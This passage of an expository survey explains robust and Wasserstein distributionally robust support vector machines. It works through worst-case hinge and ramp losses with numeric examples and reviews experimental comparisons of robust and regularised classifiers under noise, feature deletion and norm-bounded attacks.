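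Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that if the labels are fixed and the features can take any value, the worst mean hinge loss over this ball is

(1/n) Σ_i max(0, 1 − m_i) + ε‖w‖_dual

This is the norm-regularised objective divided by n, and it is exact for separable data too.

The upper bound follows as before. Moving a mass q over a distance s raises the mean loss by at most qs‖w‖_dual, and the products qs sum to at most ε, so the total increase is at most ε‖w‖_dual.

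For the lower bound, the adversary can split an example. Moving a fraction q of one example's mass costs only q/n per unit of distance, so this fraction can travel a distance of nε/q. If the example has margin m, moving the fraction straight towards the hyperplane and beyond raises the mean loss by

ε‖w‖_dual − (q/n) max(0, m − 1)

provided that the fraction ends up with a margin below 1. The subtracted term is the part of the movement that causes no loss, because the margin is still above 1. It disappears as q approaches zero.

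Take the positive example at 2 and the negative one at −2, with w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.5. Both margins are 2. The adversary moves part of the positive example to the left:

| Fraction moved | Distance | Loss of the moved part | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 0.495 |

The mean loss approaches ε‖w‖_dual = 0.5 but never reaches it. If some example has a margin of at most 1, the mean loss reaches the limit when all of that example is moved.

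A total budget c corresponds to ε = c/n, so with 1,000 messages, c = 100 gives ε = 0.1. The total-budget adversary can reach only those distributions in the ball that move each example's probability mass to a single point. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the two worst cases agree under a non-separability condition, and that otherwise the Wasserstein worst case is an upper bound on the total-budget one. They see this as an argument for the distributional model, because they know of no efficient way to compute the total-budget worst case for separable data. For the hinge loss, however, it can be computed efficiently, because the adversary does best by using the whole budget on a single example, which makes the worst case the largest of n convex functions of w and b.

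The exact result matters most for kernels such as the Gaussian, which make every training set separable. With these kernels, however, the adversary moves probability mass in feature space.

If the features have a limited range, the adversary cannot move mass arbitrarily far, and the norm penalty is only an upper bound. In the example, limiting the feature to values between −3 and 3 lowers the worst mean loss from 0.5 to 0.4. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex program for such cases.

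They also let the adversary change labels, at a cost of κ per unit of mass. The problem becomes

minimise ελ + (1/n) Σ_i max( max(0, 1 − m_i), max(0, 1 + m_i) − κλ ) over w, b and λ ≥ ‖w‖_dual

where λ is the most that the adversary can gain per unit of cost. With κ = 1 in the example, flipping labels raises the mean loss to 1.5. As κ goes to infinity, the norm-regularised SVM returns. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary regularisation assumes exact labels, which they consider unrealistic in most applications.

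### How large the ball should be

If the Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution, the worst mean loss over the ball is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data, for every classifier at once. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues calculate the radius needed for the ball to contain the true distribution with a given confidence, assuming that very large feature values are rare enough. For large n, this radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), so with 10 features, halving it takes 2,048 times as many examples. As in the pairing proof, the difficulty is that a sample cannot fill a high-dimensional region densely.

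But the ball only has to give an upper bound on the loss of linear classifiers, which depend on the data through a single score, and it can do this without containing the true distribution. By limiting the set of allowed weights, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a radius that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many examples roughly halve it, regardless of the number of features. The limit excludes weights close to zero, which they acknowledge is restrictive for classification.

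The total budget c = nε must grow roughly in proportion to √n to protect against sampling error, and in proportion to n to protect against measurement errors of constant size.

These formulas contain constants that are hard to know in practice. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, review general methods for setting the radius. They call the early theoretical bounds conservative and point to later methods that calibrate the radius by resampling the data or by empirical likelihood.

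### Other costs and losses

Changing the cost of moving mass changes the penalty. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) assigns a high cost to moving an example in a direction that changes an earlier model's score. In the limit where such movements are forbidden, the penalty is ε times the distance from w to the nearest combination of the earlier models' weights. Suppose the only earlier model is a spam filter for another company, with weights (1, 1). For w = (3, 1), the nearest multiple is (2, 2), and under the L2 norm the penalty falls from 3.16ε to 1.41ε. The classifier can use any multiple of the earlier filter's weights without a penalty, which makes sense if that filter is reliable.

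Other work changes the loss. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) covers the squared hinge loss, with a cost that grows with the square of the distance. The worst case is then the square of

√(mean squared hinge loss) + ε‖w‖_dual

which has the same form as the robust least-squares result. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) replaces the mean loss by the average of the worst losses. For the worst tenth, the penalty is ten times as large, because the adversary can concentrate the movement on examples that count ten times as much. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine* (2024) extends the approach to more than two classes.

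*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses the hinge-loss formula when some of the training data may be corrupt. Its analysis limits the length of w to 1/(λσ), where σ² bounds the mean squared value of the features in any direction and λ is a small number. This limit raises the expected hinge loss by at most a constant multiple of λ.

### The worst error rate

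Because the hinge loss has no upper limit, the adversary in the hinge-loss result may have to move a tiny share of the mass an enormous distance, which is not a realistic model of measurement error or spam. An adversary that tries to raise the error rate instead gains nothing by moving mass further than the boundary. Its best attack moves the examples closest to the boundary just across it, until the budget runs out. In the two-point example, each point is at a distance of 2 from the boundary, so with ε = 0.5 the adversary can move a quarter of the total mass, and the worst error rate is 25%.

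*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) studies this quantity separately from losses such as the hinge. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Ho-Nguyen and Wright showed in 2023 that Wasserstein robustness for linear classification is equivalent to minimising a regularised ramp loss. LP duality shows why this is true for the error rate. Let λ be a price per unit of transport cost. The distance from example i to the boundary is max(0, m_i)/‖w‖_dual, and moving it across gains one error, so the worst error rate is

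the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of ελ + (1/n) Σ_i max(0, 1 − λ max(0, m_i)/‖w‖_dual)

Rescaling w and b so that ‖w‖_dual = λ leaves the boundary in place. Finding the boundary with the lowest worst error rate therefore means minimising

ε‖w‖_dual + (1/n) Σ_i min(1, max(0, 1 − m_i))

This is the norm-regularised SVM with the hinge loss capped at 1, which is called the ramp loss. The hinge and ramp objectives agree for any classifier that makes no training errors. Otherwise the hinge objective is larger, so it is still an upper bound on the worst error rate. The ramp objective is less sensitive to outliers, but it is not convex and takes much more computation to minimise.

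### Random noise without an adversary

If the noise is random, a trainer can also minimise the average loss instead of the worst case. *Gaussian Robust Classification* replaces each training example with a Gaussian cloud around it and averages the hinge loss over the cloud. Only the score matters, and its standard deviation is s = σ‖w‖₂ if every feature has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The average loss is

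(1 − m_i) Φ((1 − m_i)/s) + s φ((1 − m_i)/s)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and φ is its density. (The thesis writes Φ as "erf", which usually means a different function.) The result is a smooth curve that lies slightly above the hinge loss. With s = 1, it compares as follows with the worst case in an L2 ball of radius σ:

| Margin | Hinge loss | Average over the cloud | Worst case in the ball |
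|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.008 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.083 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.399 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

Unlike an adversary, random noise adds almost nothing to the average loss of an example far on the wrong side of the boundary, because movements towards the boundary and away from it cancel. The noise matters mainly near a margin of 1, where the hinge loss bends. Averaging the loss over Gaussian noise therefore adds no separate norm penalty to the objective.

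The norm of w still affects the loss, because larger weights widen the range of scores. This keeps the weights finite even for separable data. For the points 2 and −2 with σ = 1, the average loss is smallest at w = 2.3, whereas the norm-regularised SVM has w = 0.5 for any total budget c between 0 and 4.

The thesis also includes an adversary, who chooses the covariance of the cloud, with total variance at most σ². The adversary puts all the variance in the direction of w, which again gives s = σ‖w‖₂ and the same formula. The thesis justifies the Gaussian shape by calling it the most problematic noise, since it has the highest entropy for a given variance. But noise with lower entropy can give a higher hinge loss. At a margin of 1, noise that shifts the score by +s or −s with equal probability gives an average loss of 0.5s, compared with 0.4s for Gaussian noise of the same variance.

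## What experiments show

Robust training might make a classifier more accurate on ordinary new examples, or it might limit the damage from manipulated ones. An experiment that measures one benefit is poor evidence of the other. On ordinary test data, robust SVMs tend to be more accurate than SVMs with no penalty on the weights, but they hardly differ from regularised ones. On manipulated data, theory predicts that how robust and regularised SVMs compare depends on whether the penalty suits the attack.

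### Accuracy on 75 data sets

*Robust Classification* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compares robust and ordinary classifiers on 75 data sets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. The data sets have between 47 and 245,057 examples and up to 857 features. The task in each was to tell the first class from all the others.

The feature-robust SVM of Bertsimas and colleagues gives every example the same budget ρ, measured in L∞, and has no separate penalty on the weights. They left out the usual penalty because they regard it as a form of robustness already and did not want to count robustness twice. The main baseline is the same program with ρ = 0, which minimises the plain hinge loss without any regularisation.

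They trained on 60% of each data set, chose the ρ that gave the highest accuracy on another 20%, retrained on the combined 80%, and tested on the remaining 20%. They did this for five random splits. The candidates included ρ = 0, which gives the baseline, so the baseline could be chosen when robustness did not improve validation accuracy.

The feature-robust SVM was more accurate than the baseline on 37 data sets, less accurate on 19 and equally accurate on 19. The table shows the four data sets with the largest gains, two medium-sized ones that other robust SVM papers also use, and the one with the largest loss. The last column gives results for an ordinary SVM with an L1 penalty.

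| Data set | Examples | No penalty | Feature-robust | L1-regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill-Valley | 606 | 58.8% | 96.2% | 83.6% |
| Flags | 194 | 69.2% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Cylinder Bands | 277 | 55.6% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Arrhythmia | 68 | 56.9% | 70.8% | 61.5% |
| Breast Cancer Diagnostic | 569 | 93.5% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 92.9% |
| Monks 1 | 124 | 82.4% | 73.6% | 69.6% |

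The Cylinder Bands and Arrhythmia datasets have more features than examples. In such data, many hyperplanes usually separate the training examples with zero hinge loss, so minimising the hinge loss alone does not determine which one to choose. Almost any penalty on the weights should help here, whether it is inside the hinge loss or added outside it.

Across all 75 data sets, the average difference in accuracy between the feature-robust and the L1-regularised SVM was 0.2 ± 0.4 percentage points, as expected from the rescaling argument for equal budgets.

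Individual data sets still differ, probably because of tuning and chance. On Hill-Valley, for example, the regularised SVM may have needed a weaker penalty than any that Bertsimas and colleagues tried. The two methods also did not always use the same splits. On Hayes-Roth, the published accuracies are possible only if the regularised SVM had 27 test examples per split and the robust SVMs had 26.

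Protection against feature errors took little extra computation. On a data set with 12,960 examples, it increased training time from 0.05 to 0.36 seconds.

### The 5.3% gain

The best-known figure from this study, an average gain of 5.3 percentage points, comes from a different classifier, which protects against wrong labels as well as feature errors. It assumes that up to Γ of the training labels may be wrong, which requires integer variables. Training it on the same 12,960 examples took 92 seconds.

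The figure also covers only 21 of the 75 data sets, those with many features and a low baseline accuracy. If p is the number of features and a is the baseline's accuracy on the training data in per cent, the condition is

log₁₀ p ≥ 0.05a − 2.5

With 10 features, a must be at most 70%, and with 100 features at most 90%. On the other 54 data sets, accuracy changed by −0.2 ± 0.3 points. Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the condition for deciding when to use robust classification. However, they chose its coefficients by hand and measured the gain on the same data sets, so it may work less well on new ones. A few data sets also strongly influence the average. If Hill-Valley is among the 21, as its 100 or so features and low accuracy suggest, it accounts for about a third of the total gain.

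Against the L1-regularised SVM, the advantage disappears. The classifier with both kinds of protection was better on 26 data sets, worse on 35 and equal on 14. On data sets that meet the condition it gained 0.5 ± 1.1 points, and on the rest it lost 0.7 ± 0.5. (The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 2.1 points, which does not match its results table.)

The combined classifier can do worse than the baseline, the feature-robust SVM and the label-robust SVM, even though it includes all three as special cases. This is because choosing its two parameters on a small validation set is unreliable. On one data set with 120 examples, the three simpler classifiers made no test errors, while the combined one had a test accuracy of 90.8%.

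Bertsimas and colleagues also ran 2,000 trials on artificial data with two features. Each trial had 25 points around (1.5, 1.5) in one class, 25 around (−1.5, −1.5) in the other, and 10 outliers around the origin with random labels. They tested the classifiers on 10,000 points without outliers:

| SVM | Average error | Error at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| L1-regularised | 2.64% | 3.94% |
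| No penalty | 2.57% | 3.77% |
| Robust to feature errors | 2.52% | 3.65% |
| Robust to label errors | 2.40% | 3.38% |
| Robust to both | 2.36% | 3.33% |

Label robustness helped most, as one would expect when a sixth of the points have random labels. The feature-robust SVM beat the regularised one by 0.13 percentage points, although both can produce the same boundaries on data that no line separates. The difference is probably due to tuning, because the validation sets had only 15 points, so one mistake changed the validation accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

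### Raising the uncertainty or lowering C

In *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026), raising the uncertainty acted much like lowering C. This suggests that robustness resembles regularisation even where no exact result applies. The experiment used 100 wines, half for training and half for testing.

The uncertainty set is designed for features that are always positive. The adversary multiplies each feature by a factor z, and the size of the change is z − ln z − 1. Halving a feature counts as 0.19 and doubling it as 0.31. Reducing it to zero would be an infinitely large change, so no feature can reach zero. A parameter τ limits the norm of these changes for each wine separately.

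Raising τ and lowering C have similar effects on both the test accuracy and the optimal value of the problem. This similarity is informative because neither the equivalence theorem nor the rescaling argument applies when each wine has its own budget and the adversary can change a large value by more than a small one. The comparison is rough, however, because it uses only one split of 100 wines, and each test wine changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

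### Robust SVMs that keep the usual penalty

A comparison is fairer when both methods include a penalty and both are tuned. In *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines*, Asimit, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of comparison for two new classifiers that keep the term ½‖w‖₂².

The first, SP-SVM, assumes that a single feature k is noisy and requires each example to meet its margin constraint with probability at least α. For Gaussian noise, this lowers the margin by a|w_k|, where a is the feature's standard deviation times the normal quantile of α. Asimit and colleagues usually chose the feature with the largest standard deviation. They tried values of α from 0.5 to 0.6, so a was at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

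The second, EEL-SVM, replaces the average hinge loss with the average of only the largest losses, for instance the largest 70%. It has no uncertainty set for the features.

Asimit and colleagues compared SP-SVM and EEL-SVM with the ordinary SVM and three SVMs that use other losses. They used a Gaussian kernel and tuned every method by cross-validation. They tested the methods on ten public data sets, each in its original form and with random noise added at three levels, for a total of 40 cases. EEL-SVM had the highest accuracy, alone or tied, in 14 cases, SP-SVM in 11 and the ordinary SVM in 7.

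First places exaggerate the differences, because a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of three. Averaging the published accuracies over the ten data sets gives these differences from the ordinary SVM, in percentage points:

| Signal-to-noise setting | SP-SVM | EEL-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | +0.60 | −0.13 |
| 10 (least noise) | +0.23 | +0.38 |
| 5 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| 1 (most noise) | +0.04 | −0.33 |

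EEL-SVM came first most often but was slightly less accurate than the ordinary SVM on average. SP-SVM was slightly more accurate, but about nine tenths of its total gain comes from one data set, Diabetes. Its lead almost vanishes as the noise increases, whereas it should grow if SP-SVM gained by resisting noise. This may be because SP-SVM protects only one feature.

SP-SVM looked better on artificial data, where Asimit and colleagues knew the true boundary and placed contaminated points (5% or 10%) around its centre. Its boundary was closer to the true one than the ordinary SVM's in all 12 settings. But they fixed C at 100 for every method and tuned only the additional parameters, so the ordinary SVM could not be tuned to handle the contamination with a stronger penalty. Their distance measure also multiplies the boundary's average error by its spread, so a method that is right on average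 scores well even if it varies a lot between samples.

They also classified applications for second mortgages in two US states. In Maine, SP-SVM and the ordinary SVM had the same accuracy, 70.8%. In Vermont, SP-SVM correctly classified 91.7% of the 648 test applications and the ordinary SVM 90.7%, a difference of six applications. Lenders had approved 92.1% of these applications, so approving every one would have been more accurate than either model. SP-SVM came close to doing this, rejecting only 1.1%.

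Robust training may have benefits that test accuracy does not measure. In *Stable Classification*, Bertsimas, Dunn and Paskov (2022) studied how much a classifier and its predictions change when the training data change slightly. They applied robust optimisation to SVMs and three other methods on 30 data sets. Stability improved substantially, but accuracy improved only in some cases. A hospital that regularly retrains a classifier on new patients might value this stability, since a few additional records should not change the predictions for other patients.

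### Accuracy against attack strength

An evaluator can calculate the effect of a norm-bounded attack on a linear classifier without simulating it. If an attacker can move every test example by up to r, the classifier fails on exactly the examples that it already misclassifies or that lie within r of the hyperplane. Sorting the distances m_i/‖w‖_dual therefore gives the accuracy for every attack strength.

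An artificial example shows how much the norm matters. Suppose there are 100 features, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The two classes have means of +1 and −1 in the first four features, and +0.2 and −0.2 in the other 96. A sparse classifier gives a weight of 1 to the first four features and ignores the rest. An even classifier gives all 100 a weight of 1. With b = 0, the accuracies are:

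| Attack on every test example | Sparse classifier | Even classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| L1, size 1 | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| L1, size 2 | 84.1% | 98.3% |
| L1, size 4 | 50.0% | 97.3% |
| L∞, size 0.1 | 96.4% | 90.7% |
| L∞, size 0.2 | 94.5% | 62.6% |
| L∞, size 0.3 | 91.9% | 24.8% |

An L1 attack of size 2 lowers every margin by 2 for both classifiers. The average margin is only 4 for the sparse classifier, compared with 23.2 for the even one. An L∞ attack of size 0.2 lowers the sparse classifier's margins by 0.8 and the even classifier's by 20.

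The L∞ penalty favours weights of similar size and the L1 penalty favours sparse weights, so each classifier in this example is much more robust to the attack its penalty is meant for. The difference may be less clear on real data.

Demontis and colleagues study this link between the penalty and the attack in spam and malware detection, and examine how security relates to sparsity. Sparse classifiers have few nonzero weights, so they need less memory and processing time, which is useful on phones and embedded devices. In the example above, the sparse classifier needs only 4% of the multiplications, but an L1 attack of size 4 reduces its accuracy to chance.

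Demontis and colleagues report that a suitable regulariser can improve both security and sparsity in these applications. In theory, a compromise may be possible because a penalty of the form λ‖w‖₁ + μ‖w‖∞ removes features that contribute little and keeps any remaining weight from becoming much larger than the others.

### Deleted features

Some changes at test time remove information altogether. A sensor can fail, or a diagnosis system trained on patients who took every test may have to diagnose patients who did not. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) train classifiers to withstand the worst-case deletion of features. They illustrate the method on spam filtering and handwritten digits, where they consider deletion realistic noise.

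Deleting feature j of example i sets x_ij to zero and lowers the margin by y_i w_j x_ij. An adversary who may delete up to K features can lower the margin by at most the sum of the K largest positive values of this product. LP duality handles this sum as it did when at most Γ features could change. Adding the penalty ½‖w‖₂² then gives a quadratic program, the type of problem that Globerson and Roweis solve.

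Suppose a spam filter uses four words that suggest spam, with each feature equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and b = −2. With weights (3, 1, 1, 1), a spam message containing all four words has a margin of 4, and deleting the first word lowers it to 1. With weights of 1.5 each, the margin is also 4, but deleting any one word only lowers it to 2.5. Spreading the weight therefore limits the damage from a single deletion, which is consistent with using an L∞ penalty.

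But the worst deletion also depends on what the message contains. If another spam message lacks the first word, the adversary cannot exploit that word's weight of 3 by deleting it. A norm penalty includes the weight regardless of how often the word occurs or which other words accompany it. Globerson and Roweis object to ordinary regularisation for this reason. They consider it too generic to provide robustness suited to a particular task.

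Their adversary chooses which features to delete after seeing the weights. The experiments on missing data with second-order cone programs instead deleted features at random, which usually does much less harm. Deleting one word at random from the four-word message lowers the margin by 1.5 on average under either set of weights, so the two filters would have the same average margin in a test with random deletions.

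### Limits of the evidence

Bertsimas and colleagues used 75 data sets, 50 of which have fewer than 1,000 examples. For a data set with 80 examples, the five test sets together give 80 predictions, so an accuracy of about 70% has a standard error of about five percentage points. Averaging over many data sets reduces this uncertainty, but the result for any one of them may be due to chance. Results on small tables with a few dozen features are also weak evidence about text classifiers with 10,000 words, where the difference between L1 and L∞ perturbations is far larger.

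The choice of radius limits the evidence further. Bertsimas and colleagues normalised the features and chose one value of ρ by validation, which makes ρ a tuning parameter like C. Their experiments therefore do not test robust training where it has more to offer, when some measurements are less reliable than others. Such a test requires data on measurement error, and in the work on molecular profiles this error had to be estimated.

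Validation on clean data can also lead to the wrong choice when an attack is likely. In the example with 100 features, it would favour the even classifier, which has an accuracy of 99.0%, over the sparse one, which has 97.7%. Under an L∞ attack of size 0.2, the even classifier's accuracy falls to 62.6%, compared with 94.5% for the sparse one. A trainer who expects such an attack should apply it to the validation data as well.

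Testing a classifier with random noise does not show how well it would withstand an attack. If each feature of each test example shifts by 0.2 up or down at random, the even classifier's accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%, because most of the changes cancel. The noise experiments of Asimit and colleagues, like Maggioni and Spinelli's tests on clean data, therefore provide little evidence about deliberate manipulation.

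Tests that include an attack can still be too favourable if the attack has the same shape as the perturbations used in training. For example, training the even classifier against L1 perturbations and testing it against L1 attacks would give an accuracy of at least 97% at every strength in the table. But an attacker who can change every feature slightly could go outside the L1 ball.
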